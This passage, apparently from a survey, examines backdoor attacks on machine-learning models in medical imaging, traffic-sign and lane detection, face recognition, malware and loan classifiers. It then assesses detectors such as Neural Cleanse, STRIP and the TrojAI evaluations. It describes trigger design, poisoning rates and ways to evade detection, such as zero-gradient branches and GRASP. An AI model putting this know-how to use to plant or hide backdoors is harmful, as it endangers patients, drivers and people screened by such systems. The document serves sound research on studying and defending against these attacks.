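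Other inputs are easier to reach. A patient who photographs a mole could put a sticker or a pen mark beside it, although this would work only with a trigger that still works when photographed. In a model that reads patient records, the trigger could be a set of field values, as in the attacks on tables of data described earlier. A clerk could type those values in, as could the patient if the form asks for them.

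The possible motives depend on whether the error is a false positive or a false negative. A clinic paid per procedure gains from false positives. A pilot or lorry driver who has to pass a medical examination gains from a false negative, as does someone who wants a particular patient to go untreated. The clinic needs the trigger in many inputs and the pilot or driver only in their own, but someone targeting a patient needs access to that patient's records or scans.

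### Whether a clinician would catch the error

An X-ray containing the trigger still shows the disease, so a radiologist who reads it properly can overrule the model. How often that happens depends on the order of work. If the radiologist records a reading before seeing the model's answer, the two will conflict and someone has to resolve the disagreement. If the radiologist sees the model's answer first, it may influence the reading. If the model sorts the scans and ranks this one last, a radiologist may not look at it in time.

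A model's explanations can fail to expose a backdoor. The attacks in *Birds look like cars* manipulated the explanations as well as the answers, so a doctor using PIP-Net can't count on the explanation to highlight a strange mark in the corner of the image.

The chance that clinicians correct a wrong answer matters more than the choice of attack. In the illustration, the hospital's model gives 95 wrong answers. If clinicians correct half of them, about 48 go through, and if they correct 95%, about five do. That is a tenfold difference, while the strongest attack in the table succeeds only 1.2 times as often as the weakest. Khan and colleagues measured the models' answers, not what clinicians did with them, so a 99% attack success rate doesn't mean that 99% of the affected patients would get the wrong treatment. A hospital could estimate its own c by mixing known wrong answers into a practice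 session and counting how many the readers accept.

Consumer apps have no such reader. Li and colleagues inserted a branch into skin-cancer and diabetic-eye apps that run on a phone, and a user who gets a reassuring answer from one may never see a doctor.

### Traffic signs in ultraviolet light

A trigger on the road is easier to place than one in a scan, but it has to work at different distances and in changing light. In *FIGhost*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) painted a heart on the upper half of a traffic sign in fluorescent ink, which is transparent until an ultraviolet lamp makes it glow red. The attacker can choose when to activate the backdoor and can hide the trigger afterwards by switching off the lamp. The attacker must also have trained the model and persuaded a developer to download it.

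The researchers tested two object detectors, which find and label signs in a picture, and two vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture. They tried to make each model miss a real sign, detect a stop sign on a blank board, and classify other signs as stop signs. They took 104 photographs with a phone on a closed road, with the camera and lamp 5 metres from a 60-centimetre sign. The attacks succeeded between 94.2% and 100% of the time, and the worst combination failed in six photographs. The detectors' precision on clean signs fell by an average of 0.14 percentage points.

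They then changed one condition at a time, using the attack that makes other signs look like stop signs.

| Condition | Success across the models tested |
|---|---|
| 120-watt lamp, daylight of 1,000 lux | 96–100% |
| Lamp reduced to 40 watts | 84–89% |
| Daylight increased to 3,000 lux | 84–90% |
| Rain | 89–93% |
| Fog | 88–92% |

Success also dropped sharply when the camera was more than 20 metres from the sign, and the attack could fail if the lamp was that far away. Yuan and colleagues recommend dim light, which probably matters more than the table suggests, because direct sunlight is tens of thousands of lux, far beyond the brightest setting tested there. They report 91–96% success in "sunny" weather, but given the drop at 3,000 lux, that test was probably done in shade or with the sun low. It is unclear whether the ink works at noon in summer.

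### Lane markings, traffic cones and mud

A lane detector returns lines, as sets of points, instead of a label, so an error bends or shifts the path the car tries to follow. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) used two traffic cones next to the lane boundary, one upright and one fallen, as the trigger. They assume the attacker works for a company that labels training pictures, a job developers often contract out.

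They altered up to 100 of 3,626 training pictures and measured the angle between the true direction of travel and the one the model predicted. On pictures with the cones, the average error was 18.5 to 25.7 degrees, depending on the type of detector, compared with 0.8 to 3.1 degrees for untampered models. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car driving at 20 degrees to its lane would cover 10 metres in 0.7 seconds and end up 3.4 metres to the side, about the width of a lane.

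A second version of the attack is not visible to people who inspect the training data. Training software usually shrinks pictures first, and an attacker can adjust a few pixels so that the small version shows something different from the large one. A person who checks the full-sized picture sees a right-hand bend with a correct label. After shrinking, the picture shows a left-hand bend with two cones, still labelled as a right-hand bend. This version produced errors of 21 to 35 degrees.

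Han and colleagues also tried the attack on real roads with a development car that runs Baidu's Apollo driving software and a smaller unmanned ground vehicle. The ground vehicle mistook a right turn for a left turn and drove into trees at the roadside. The paper doesn't give the number of runs, so these tests show that the attack can work but not how often it does.

*Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that the cones became much less effective when their position or the lighting changed. In tests on digital images with one common detector, 94.2% of lane points landed within 20 pixels of where the attacker wanted them when the cones were in their original position. That fell to 55.3% after the researchers moved the cones and 51.4% in simulated sunlight. Even these low scores may overstate the attack's effect. One detector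 scored about 53% with two other triggers under every condition, including the condition used in training, which suggests that a trigger with no effect would also score about 53%.

Their own trigger is a scattering of brown pixels, in any shape, that imitates mud. It averaged 83% to 95% across four detectors and all conditions. They then put the model in a small robot car and had it drive along a straight indoor track at 1 kilometre an hour, with A4-sized printed stickers as the mud. The table shows how often the robot left its lane in 20 runs.

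| Camera and light | Clean track and lens | Mud stickers on the track | Dirt on the lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level, ordinary room light | 5% | 95% | 85% |
| Tilted down 30 degrees | 5% | 90% | 85% |
| Level, bright light | 10% | 90% | 75% |

This is the clearest physical result in the lane studies because it includes runs without the trigger and a count of what the vehicle did. But a car on a road moves 50 or 100 times as fast, and an A4 sheet is a much smaller part of its view. Mud also gets onto roads without an attacker, so every car with the model might swerve on a dirty road, which would soon expose the backdoor.

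*Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) reports a later cone attack that scored 57% on 100 pictures taken by day and night in four closed-road settings, and 45% to 49% after the researchers digitally added rain, blur or obstructions. The attack worked about half the time if these are percentages of pictures, but the cones may have done almost nothing if they are percentages of lane points, as in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

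### From a wrong answer to a wrong manoeuvre

A car doesn't act on single pictures. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested how this affects attacks on four car models on sale in the United States. The attacks used adversarial patches, which exploit weaknesses in an untampered model, to hide stop signs and 25-mile-an-hour speed limit signs. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect, and the overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

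A backdoor might do better, because its author has already altered the model, while Wang and colleagues had to design patches for models they couldn't see. But one likely reason for the failures applies to backdoors too. Once these cars have detected a sign, they remember it until they have passed it. To hide a sign, an attack has to succeed every time the car might detect it, whereas a false sign has to appear only once. If an attack succeeds with probability p at each of k independent moments, then

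chance that a real sign stays hidden = p^k

chance that a false sign registers = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 95% and 20 moments, the real sign stays hidden 36% of the time, and the false sign registers almost always. In practice, successive pictures are similar, so a trigger that works in one will probably work in the next. The chance of hiding the real sign is therefore probably between 36% and 95%.

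This weakens the standard example of the stop sign with a yellow note, because the attack fails if the car reads the sign correctly even once on its approach. The 20-metre limit of the fluorescent heart also matters more than Yuan and colleagues argue. They reason that a car decides what to do when it is close to the sign, but a car that has already read the sign correctly from 30 metres will remember the right answer. The opposite attack, which makes the car see a stop sign on a blank board, becomes easier, so sudden braking for no reason is a more likely result than a missed stop. Some cars only display the sign to the driver, who can still look at the real one.

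Memory helps less if the backdoor affects everything the car plans from. *BadDreamer* (2026) attacks a world model, which predicts how the scene ahead will develop so that another module can choose what the car does. When a delivery rider in a yellow helmet appears, the model predicts a clear road and the car plans to keep going. The false prediction appeared in 92.5% of cases and the wrong action in 86.2%, so the planning module corrected few of these errors. The rider is both the trigger and the person in danger, and nobody has to place a trigger in the scene. But the backdoor wasn't very selective. A rider in blue set off the wrong action 24.6% of the time, and a yellow bicycle did so 31.4% of the time.

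*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) describes a backdoor whose trigger is a particular sequence of movements by several other vehicles rather than a visual cue. The attackers would have to drive those vehicles. The researchers tested five driving agents in simulation and trained the backdoor to ignore sequences that only resembled the trigger.

These studies differ in how much of the system they tested.

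| What the researchers tested | Studies |
|---|---|
| Models on digital images | Khan and colleagues; *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*; *Birds look like cars*; the first tests by Han and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues |
| Driving software without a vehicle | *BadDreamer*; *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* |
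| Models on photographs of real triggers | Yuan and colleagues; *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* |
| A robot or test vehicle | Zhang and colleagues; Han and colleagues |
| Cars on sale to the public | Wang and colleagues, without a backdoor |

The evidence lacks a test of a backdoor in a car that also has maps and several kinds of sensor. A map could show a stop sign that the camera misses, but it would not show a delivery rider. A laser scanner might detect the rider. If it did so 98 times in 100, independently of the camera, and the car braked whenever either sensor detected an obstacle, the 86.2% in *BadDreamer* would fall to 1.7%. However, if a single tampered model combines the data from both sensors, it can miss the rider even when the scanner detects one.

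## What happens when the model decides who or what gets through?

To exploit a backdoor in a car's or hospital's model, an attacker has to get the trigger onto the road or into the image archive. When a model screens people or what they submit, the attacker can put the trigger in his own input. A visitor can wear it in front of a door camera, a criminal can write it into his malware, and a borrower can type it into her loan application. Anyone who sends traffic past an intrusion detector or uploads a video to a site that filters content can do the same.

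The attacker also tends to want errors that nobody reports. A fraudster whose payment a bank wrongly approves won't complain, as a wrongly refused customer would, and the payment looks like all the others that went through. Suppose a bank reviews every payment its model flags but only one in 1,000 of those it passes. If a backdoor lets 50 fraudulent payments through, the chance that none of them is reviewed is 0.999^50, or about 95%. In the damage formula, the attacker sets the number of triggered inputs, and the chance of correction may be close to zero.

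### Sunglasses, tattoos and earrings

In most early experiments on faces, researchers edited the trigger into the image file. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), Wenger, Passanati and colleagues tested whether everyday objects on real faces would work as triggers. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, with and without seven objects. They then trained three standard networks to tell the ten people apart, using data in which 25% of the photographs showed the trigger and carried a false name. Untampered versions of the networks were 99% to 100% accurate.

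| Object | Attack success, VGG16 | Attack success, DenseNet | Attack success, ResNet50 | Lowest clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% | 96% | 98% | 90% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% | 99% |
| Face tattoo, outline | 99% | 95% | 99% | 90% |
| Face tattoo, filled in | 99% | 95% | 99% | 90% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% | 94% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% | 94% |
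| Clip-on earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% | 63% |

The earrings failed because they sit at the edge of the face, and face networks rely mainly on the middle. When the researchers digitally moved the earrings onto the face, the success rate on VGG16 rose from 69% to 99%, and when they moved the sunglasses off it, the rate fell from 99% to 81%. They describe the effect on clean photographs as negligible, which is fair for the sunglasses, but the stickers and tattoos lowered some networks' accuracy on those photographs by up to ten points.

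Few attackers could falsify a quarter of the training data. Wenger and colleagues therefore added their volunteers to a collection of 65 public figures and altered only a quarter of the volunteers' photographs. Four of the six remaining objects still set off the backdoor at least 97% of the time, while the stickers did so 85% of the time and the tape 68%. An attacker doesn't need photographs of people wearing the object, because real sunglasses and bandanas set off the backdoor after the researchers edited images of them into the training pictures.

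The volunteers wore the same objects in training and in the tests. *Trembling triggers* points out that an attack's success in practice depends on how a backdoor responds to a trigger that only resembles the original. Triggers have also become less conspicuous. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) describes an attack that uses subtle make-up.

### How one enrolled person can let in everyone else

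The networks in that study chose from a fixed list of names. A real door or border gate can't work that way, because people join and leave. Instead, a model called the feature extractor turns a visitor's face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the system compares it with the one stored at enrolment. The face-login app that Li and colleagues altered works the same way.

A toy extractor with three numbers shows how a backdoor can exploit this. Say that two faces match if the cosine of the angle between their embeddings is above 0.5. Ann's face gives (1, 0, 0) and Ben's gives (0, 1, 0), so the cosine is 0 and they don't match. The backdoor responds to a particular pair of glasses by adding 10 to the third number. With both of them wearing the glasses, Ann's embedding is (1, 0, 10) and Ben's is (0, 1, 10):

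cosine = (1·0 + 0·1 + 10·10) ÷ (√101 × √101) = 100 ÷ 101 = 0.99

If Ann works for the company and wears the glasses when she enrols, Ben or anyone else wearing an identical pair can enter as Ann. Ann will also have to wear the glasses to get in, but nobody else's comparisons change.

Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested this attack on complete face recognition systems. In each system, a detector finds the face, an alignment step straightens it, a liveness check rejects printed photographs and video replays, and an extractor computes the embedding. The researchers built 20 such systems and put a backdoor into one model at a time. They calculated the success of the whole attack as

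success = share of faces detected × share that pass the liveness check × share of pairs that match

The extractor is the obvious target, and some backdoored extractors, tested alone, matched 100% of pairs wearing the trigger. In a complete system, however, the liveness check let through only about 20% of the pictures of people with a small patch on their face, so the whole attack can't have worked more than about a fifth of the time. Backdoors in other parts of the system did better. The second row of the table gives the best result across all 20 systems, and the other rows give results for just one of them.

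| Model with the backdoor | Trigger | Success of the whole attack |
|---|---|---|
| Detector, made to report a face that isn't there | Small patch / wave pattern | 58.1% / 71.8% |
| Detector, made to misplace the eyes and mouth | Best result | 93.4% |
| Liveness check | Glasses / wave pattern | 52.5% / 82.5% |
| Extractor | Wave pattern | 71.3% |

The misplaced eyes and mouth make the alignment step twist the face. The liveness check and the extractor were not trained on twisted faces, so the liveness check passes them and the extractor confuses them with one another, although neither model has a backdoor.

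Part of the success may not be due to the backdoor. When the backdoor was in the liveness check, the untampered extractor must still have matched at least 52.5% of the pairs wearing the same glasses and at least 82.5% of those covered by the wave pattern, according to the researchers' formula. Such triggers hide so much of the face that they work partly as adversarial examples. These tests also added every trigger digitally, and a faint wave across the whole face would be hard to wear. The glasses are the closest to a practical disguise, and they worked about half the time.

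The attack needs an insider to enrol with the trigger. An attacker who could match people who had enrolled normally wouldn't need an insider. *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (2021) proposed a backdoor that makes one chosen face match everybody's. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), this backdoor succeeded more than 90% of the time with 1% of the training data poisoned. But Le Roux and colleagues never got a success rate above 15.2% with attacks of this kind on modern extractors, whose training pushes different people's embeddings far apart. In the toy example, Ben's glasses don't help him match people who enrolled without glasses, because the third number in those people's embeddings is 0.

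An attacker can also do without the insider by attacking the liveness check and holding up a photograph of an employee with the trigger on it. When Le Roux and colleagues tested the liveness check alone, at least 99.9% of fake faces with the trigger passed. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) also finds the threat realistic and notes that little research exists on it. Li and colleagues' attack on the face-login app replaced the embedding itself and needed neither an insider nor a photograph at the door.

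*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) questions whether many attackers could poison a face recognition system, since they seldom know which model it uses and can't change its training data. The objection about training data doesn't apply to someone who can replace the model file. The paper proposes an attack on untampered models, in which an insider enrols wearing a specially designed mask. Le Roux and colleagues found that this attack worked about as well as their small-patch backdoors, though the pattern is larger and more conspicuous. An insider who can enrol in a strange mask may not need a tampered model.

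### Malware that looks like harmless software

Before a computer runs a file, a malware classifier uses features such as the file's size and structure to decide whether it is dangerous. To train a classifier, a security company needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, and it gets many of them from platforms where anyone can submit a file. The platforms run several antivirus programs on each file and label it from the results.

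An attacker can't control those labels. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) therefore added a watermark, a particular combination of feature values, to harmless files and left them correctly labelled. The classifier learned to associate the watermark with harmless files. The attacker would then put the same watermark into malware.

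The researchers chose the watermark using SHAP, a method that divides a classifier's score among the features. Positive contributions push the score towards "malware" and negative ones towards "harmless". Suppose a malicious file scores 3, which corresponds to a 95% probability of malware. Adding a watermark that contributes −5 would lower the score to −2 and the probability to 12%.

The malware also has to keep working, so the attacker can't change features freely. The researchers wrote a tool that watermarks Windows programs without breaking them, and used similar methods for Android apps and PDF files. They report high success rates with several kinds of classifier and under various limits on what the attacker knew. The number of files needed is a practical obstacle, since even 1% of a training set of 10 million is 100,000 files. Severi and colleagues still think planting files in the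 training set is more realistic than supplying a backdoored model from outside, because security companies prefer to control their own training.

Rare feature values make a stronger watermark because few ordinary files contradict it, but they are also easier to spot. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) examines this trade-off and notes that values typical of harmless files may blend in better but weaken the backdoor. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) tries to make the backdoor less noticeable by protecting only the attacker's own malware. The trigger works together with patterns that this malware family already shares, so the classifier would still flag other malware if a tester copied the trigger into it.

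### Triggers made of ordinary field values

Banks and insurers mostly use tables, whose fields hold numbers or categories. A trigger with an impossible value, such as an age of 900, would be easy to catch. *CatBack* describes an attack that avoids such values. The attacker gives each category a number between 0 and 1 based on how common it is, then searches for one set of small shifts that, added to all the fields, pushes any record towards the target class. Each result is rounded to a value the field can hold, so the altered record contains only valid entries. If one occupation has the number 0.41 and another 0.61, a shift of 0.2 turns the first into the second. The same shifts change different records in different ways.

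The researchers altered between 1% and 10% of the rows in five public datasets and gave them false labels. Even at 1%, the attack usually succeeded more than 90% of the time, and accuracy on clean data barely changed. They also uploaded data with 2% of the rows altered to Vertex AI, Google's commercial model-training service. The resulting models gave the attacker's answer for 97% to 100% of records containing the trigger, and the service issued no warning.

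For card payments, *CatBack* shows more clearly that a backdoor can block genuine customers than that it can let fraudsters through. In the credit-card data, 99.8% of payments are genuine, so a model that called every payment genuine would score about 99.8% on an attack meant to produce that answer. The reported success rates of over 99.8% are therefore almost no evidence that fraud would get through. The opposite attack is more informative, because an untampered model flags very few payments, while the tampered models flagged between 86% and 100% when the trigger was present.

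A fraudster might also find it hard to change every field in a record. Tabdoor, an earlier attack by Pleiter and colleagues, changes only the three most important fields, setting each to its most common value. In *CatBack*'s comparison, Tabdoor succeeded at least 97% of the time on the card payments but only 2% to 19% of the time on census records, where the model predicts a person's income. A likely reason is that many genuine census records share these common values, and their correct labels contradict the false ones. The card data are all numbers, so even the most common exact values may rarely occur together.

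### A loan that three fields approve

Suppose a lender receives 200,000 applications a year, and a dishonest supplier adds a rule to the lender's model that approves anyone who asks for $4,350 over 27 months to buy a musical instrument. An applicant can choose all three values without lying about income or age, which the lender might check.

How often honest people set off the rule depends on how the fields go together:

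P(all three) = P(purpose) × P(term, given the purpose) × P(amount, given both)

Say that one applicant in 200 wants an instrument, one in 500 chooses 27 months and one in 1,000 asks for $4,350. If the fields were independent, one application in 100 million would match, or one every 500 years. But perhaps a chain of music shops offers 27-month loans, so one instrument buyer in ten chooses that term, and perhaps one in 20 of those wants a popular piano that costs $4,350. Then the rate is

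1/200 × 1/10 × 1/20 = 1/40,000

and five honest applicants a year set off the rule. If the lender would normally have refused 30% of them, the backdoor causes one or two accidental approvals a year, which nobody would notice among ordinary bad loans.

If the three values are common instead, held independently by 40%, 50% and 30% of applicants, 6% of all applications match. That is 12,000 a year, including 3,600 that the lender would otherwise have refused, and the lender would soon notice from its losses that something was wrong. The attacker therefore needs a rare combination, but can't use it too often, because twenty unpaid loans for the same piano would stand out to anyone who sorted the defaults by purpose and amount.

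### Backdoors against chosen people

A backdoor can also make the model reject someone it should accept. The victim won't wear a trigger for the attacker, so the trigger has to be something about the person that is already in the input.

There is good laboratory evidence that this works for faces. In *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023) changed only the last set of weights in an extractor, using a few photographs of the target and no further training. Such a change can remove the direction that all of a person's embeddings share. In the toy system, suppose two photographs of Carla give (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), with a cosine of 0.99. If the attacker sets the first number to 0 for everyone, her embeddings become (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Their cosine is 0, so the system no longer recognises her. Accuracy for other people falls only slightly, because a real embedding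 has hundreds of numbers and the change removes only one direction.

The researchers altered the network separately for each of ten celebrities. Each altered network failed to match two pictures of the chosen celebrity between 97.0% and 98.3% of the time, and its accuracy on other people usually fell by less than 0.05%. With all ten changes in one network, the attack's success rate for each celebrity fell by at most about one percentage point. The researchers could also make the network treat two people as one. After one such change, it matched Morgan Freeman with Scarlett Johansson 98.5% of the time.

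Zehavi and colleagues present the first change mainly as a way to hide somebody from surveillance cameras. At an automatic gate, the same failure would lock that person out. Merging an innocent traveller with someone on a watch list would get the traveller stopped repeatedly. The researchers didn't test either case at a working gate, but both follow directly from the errors they measured.

The evidence on lending and fraud is weaker. *CatBack* shows that a model can learn to flag nearly any record an attacker has altered, but its trigger is an artificial shift, not a trait that a group of customers shares. In principle, an attacker could use existing fields as the trigger. A postcode alone would target a neighbourhood, but adding other fields would narrow the target. If one applicant in 10,000 has a certain postcode, one in 50 a certain year of birth and one in 100 a certain occupation, and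 the three are independent, one applicant in 50 million matches all three.

People whom a tampered model wrongly rejects have a reason to complain, unlike those it wrongly approves. But a single complaint looks like a report of an ordinary error. For example, staff may tell a traveller who fails at every passport gate that his photograph is bad.

### Who checks the model's answer

These uses differ mainly in what happens after the model has let someone or something through.

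| Use | What could catch a false pass |
|---|---|
| Malware scan | Other security tools that watch what the program does |
| Border gate | An officer who compares the traveller with the passport |
| Unattended door or face login | Often nothing |
| Card payment | The cardholder, after the money has gone |
| Automatic loan approval | Missed payments, months later |
| Content filter | Complaints from people who have already seen the material |

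Malware detection has the best independent check on a tampered model. Severi and colleagues describe malware classifiers as a first line of defence within a larger system. Some security tools also run a suspicious file in an isolated environment and record its behaviour. A watermark designed to fool the classifier doesn't hide that behaviour.

In face recognition, adding a model doesn't necessarily add an independent check. A liveness test and the extractor both work on the picture the detector gives them, and a backdoor in the detector was enough to fool both. A person at the gate is a better safeguard. Australia has used automatic gates to compare travellers with their passports for more than a decade, according to *Resurrecting Trust in Facial Recognition* (2022), and an officer at such a gate could ask a traveller to take off a hat or glasses. This would defeat a worn trigger, but not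 the changes made by Zehavi and colleagues, which work on a bare face.

An office is less likely to ask its staff to remove their glasses every morning, so knowing which object to look for would help. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) presents a method for guessing the object from the compromised network. The right object, such as green sunglasses or a red hat, was among the top five guesses 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a simple brute-force search.

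## Which tests of a model's behaviour can catch the tampering?

The usual way to test a model is to measure its accuracy on labelled examples. This seldom exposes a backdoor, because the tester has to meet the trigger by luck. If a share p of inputs carries the trigger, the chance that n random test inputs include it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one input in a million contains the trigger, a test of 10,000 inputs has about a 1% chance of including it. A tester who wanted a 95% chance would need about three million labelled inputs. Even then, finding the trigger once wouldn't help much, because a classifier with 95% accuracy makes about 500 ordinary errors on 10,000 inputs, and an error caused by the trigger looks no different from the rest.

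Even a fairly common trigger is hard to notice this way. In the loan example, one honest application in 40,000 has the chosen purpose, term and amount, so 10,000 random applications have a 22% chance of including one. But approving it is wrong only if the lender should have refused, as it should for 30% of applicants, so the chance of seeing a wrong approval is about 7%.

Many triggers never occur by accident, and a tester can't try every possible one. Nine grey pixels with 256 brightness levels each can form 256⁹ patterns, or about 5 × 10²¹. A better test has to use information from the model to narrow the search.

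### Searching for the smallest trigger

Trigger inversion searches for a backdoor's trigger by measuring how the model's scores respond to small changes in the input. The best-known version, Neural Cleanse (2019), relies on the fact that a backdoor makes its target label easier to produce. A tester would have to paint over much of each picture to make an untampered model label every picture "dog", but a small sticker is enough if the model has a backdoor for "dog".

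For each class c, the search adjusts a mask k and a pattern q. The mask holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how much of that pixel to replace, and the pattern holds the replacement. The altered picture is

x′ = (1 − k)·x + k·q

The search looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

average loss(f(x′), c) + λ × (sum of k)

The loss is high when the model doesn't return c, and it is averaged over a set of clean pictures. The second term penalises large masks, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. In *LoRA as Oracle*, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) use the same search to reconstruct a trigger before removing it from a model.

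The search starts from an arbitrary mask and pattern. It calculates the gradient, which shows how the total would change if each number in the mask and pattern changed slightly, and moves every number a little in the direction that lowers the total. It repeats this many times, then starts again for the next class. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports how slow this is for a model with 250 classes: more than eight days, or about 46 minutes per class.

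The tester then compares the sizes of the masks. Suppose a model has five classes, and the smallest masks that work cover 92, 96, 100, 104 and 20 pixels. The median is 96. The distances from it are 4, 0, 4, 8 and 76, and their median, called the median absolute deviation, is 4. The anomaly score of the last class is

|20 − 96| ÷ (1.4826 × 4) = 76 ÷ 5.93 ≈ 12.8

The factor 1.4826 puts the median absolute deviation on the same scale as a standard deviation if the mask sizes follow a bell curve. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its mask is unusually small and its score is above 2, so it easily flags the fifth class. If the test used the mean (82.4) and standard deviation (31.5) instead of medians, the same class would score 1.98 and pass, because its tiny mask lowers the mean and raises the standard deviation.

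Medians keep backdoored classes from distorting the test only if most classes are clean. If the attacker plants backdoors for three of the five classes, the masks might cover 20, 22, 24, 96 and 100 pixels. The median is then 24 and the median absolute deviation is again 4, so none of the three small masks scores above 0.7.

The threshold can also produce false alarms. If a clean model's mask sizes followed a bell curve, each class would have about a 2.3% chance of falling more than two standard deviations below the median, and a model with ten classes would have about a 21% chance of at least one false alarm. Real mask sizes may not follow a bell curve, so a tester has to measure the false-alarm rate on models known to be clean.

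Some clean models contain short cuts, such as a learned association between cows and grass. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, call these "natural trojans". A detector called Ex-Ray tries to separate them from planted backdoors by checking which features a trigger changes. If Alex and Brian differ only in their noses, a trigger that makes a model identify Alex as Brian by changing nose features is probably natural, while one that relies on other features is suspicious. Adding this check to Neural Cleanse raised its accuracy by 25%. A natural short cut is a false alarm about tampering but still a weakness, since an attacker could exploit it as an adversarial example.

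Neural Cleanse also assumes that one small trigger works on every input. A backdoor that responds to a slight warp of the whole picture has no small patch to find, so the search returns a large, diffuse mask. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that such methods work against reusable patches but work less well against triggers that vary from picture to picture and backdoors planted directly in the weights. Newer versions search for warps and filters as well as patches. One of them, UNICORN, reconstructed triggers that worked 95.6% of the time on average in tests with eight kinds of attack.

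### When the gradient is zero

This search can miss an injected branch even if the branch's trigger is a small patch. DeepPayload's branch stays off unless its detector's score, g, is above 0.5. Suppose g is 0.02 for a clean picture and the search changes a pixel in a way that raises g to 0.021. The branch stays off and the output doesn't change, so the branch contributes exactly zero gradient to guide the search towards the trigger. The search follows the host model's ordinary weaknesses instead and finds a mask of ordinary size for the target class.

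The toy neuron from the discussion of edited weights is easier to find. It responds when p1 − p2 − p3 + p4 is above 1, where the four values are pixels between 0 and 1. If the search starts from random pixel values, the neuron responds about one time in 24. Its output then rises steadily as the pattern approaches the checkerboard, so the search can follow that rise to the full trigger. The logic gates respond only when both white pixels are exactly at their maximum value, which happens by chance in about one of every 66,000 starts. For a checkerboard of nine pixels, five of them white, the chance is about one in a trillion.

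Attackers can similarly make a backdoor in the weights harder to find. A TrojAI team at Indiana University found that gradient searches succeed because ordinary backdoors also respond to patterns close to the trigger. The team's attack, GRASP, changes the gradients around the trigger, and it evaded the searches while remaining effective.

However, a trigger that works only when its pixels are nearly exact is hard to present through a camera, so an attacker targeting a road-sign reader needs one that still works when the pixels vary. Trigger inversion therefore protects a road-sign reader better than it protects a service that accepts uploaded image files.

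### Stimulated neurons, practice models and blended pictures

ABS, another detector, searches the network for a single neuron that can decide the label. The tester runs clean pictures through the model and raises one neuron's output. In the toy network, setting the checkerboard neuron to 20 makes the network label nearly every cat as a dog. ABS then tries to reconstruct an input pattern that activates the suspicious neuron, to check whether a real trigger exists, according to *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026).

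The weakness of this approach is that a backdoor may need several neurons at once. Testing each neuron in a layer of 512 takes 512 tests, but the layer contains about 131,000 pairs and 22 million groups of three. The original ABS software also works only on CIFAR-10, according to its creators.

To use MNTD, a tester trains many models, plants varied backdoors in half of them and trains a classifier to tell the backdoored models from the clean ones. Yang and colleagues used 200 clean and 200 backdoored models, then trained 50 such classifiers and counted how many flagged the model being tested. The method can miss a backdoor that differs too much from the examples, and checking a large model requires training hundreds of others first.

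STRIP checks each input while the system is in use. It blends the incoming picture with several clean ones and looks at how much the answers vary. A half-transparent cat over a ship, a lorry and a horse should give different labels. If the cat picture carries a trigger that overrides everything else, every blend gets the target class. STRIP measures the variation as entropy, which in a simplified version is

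H = −Σ s·log₂(s)

where s is the share of blends that receive each label. If ten blends give five labels twice each, H is 2.3. If all ten give the same label, H is 0 and STRIP rejects the picture.

This works only if the trigger survives the blending and overrides whatever else is in the picture. The branch in HiddenLayer's test checked for pure red pixels. Blending would dilute the red, so the branch would stay inactive and the labels would vary as they do for a clean picture. A class-specific backdoor could also go undetected, because the blend no longer looks like the person the backdoor requires.

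Monitors such as STRIP have the advantage of checking the deployed system, though STRIP did little better than chance against HAMLOCK. Their main problem is false alarms. If a system receives a million pictures, one of which carries a trigger, and the monitor wrongly rejects 1% of clean pictures, the owner gets about 10,000 false alarms and at most one real one. A monitor that the research institute SRI built for TrojAI was 90% accurate with 300 reference pictures and 81% accurate with one. Neither rate would be practical where triggers are rare. Abbasi and colleagues also point out that such checks slow the system down.

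### How detectors did in TrojAI

Researchers usually test a new detector on backdoors they made themselves. In TrojAI, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran from 2020, separate evaluators made the models. In each round, the evaluators gave the competing teams some models for practice and kept the others on servers at NIST, where they ran the teams' detectors on them. Later rounds had fewer practice models, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored.

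The evaluators came to rely on AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows some of the results Reese and colleagues list for teams using trigger inversion.

| Task and date of round | Purdue | Indiana | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 0.91 | – | – |
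| Image classification, August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Image classification, December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | – | – | 0.86 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | – | – |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | – | – |
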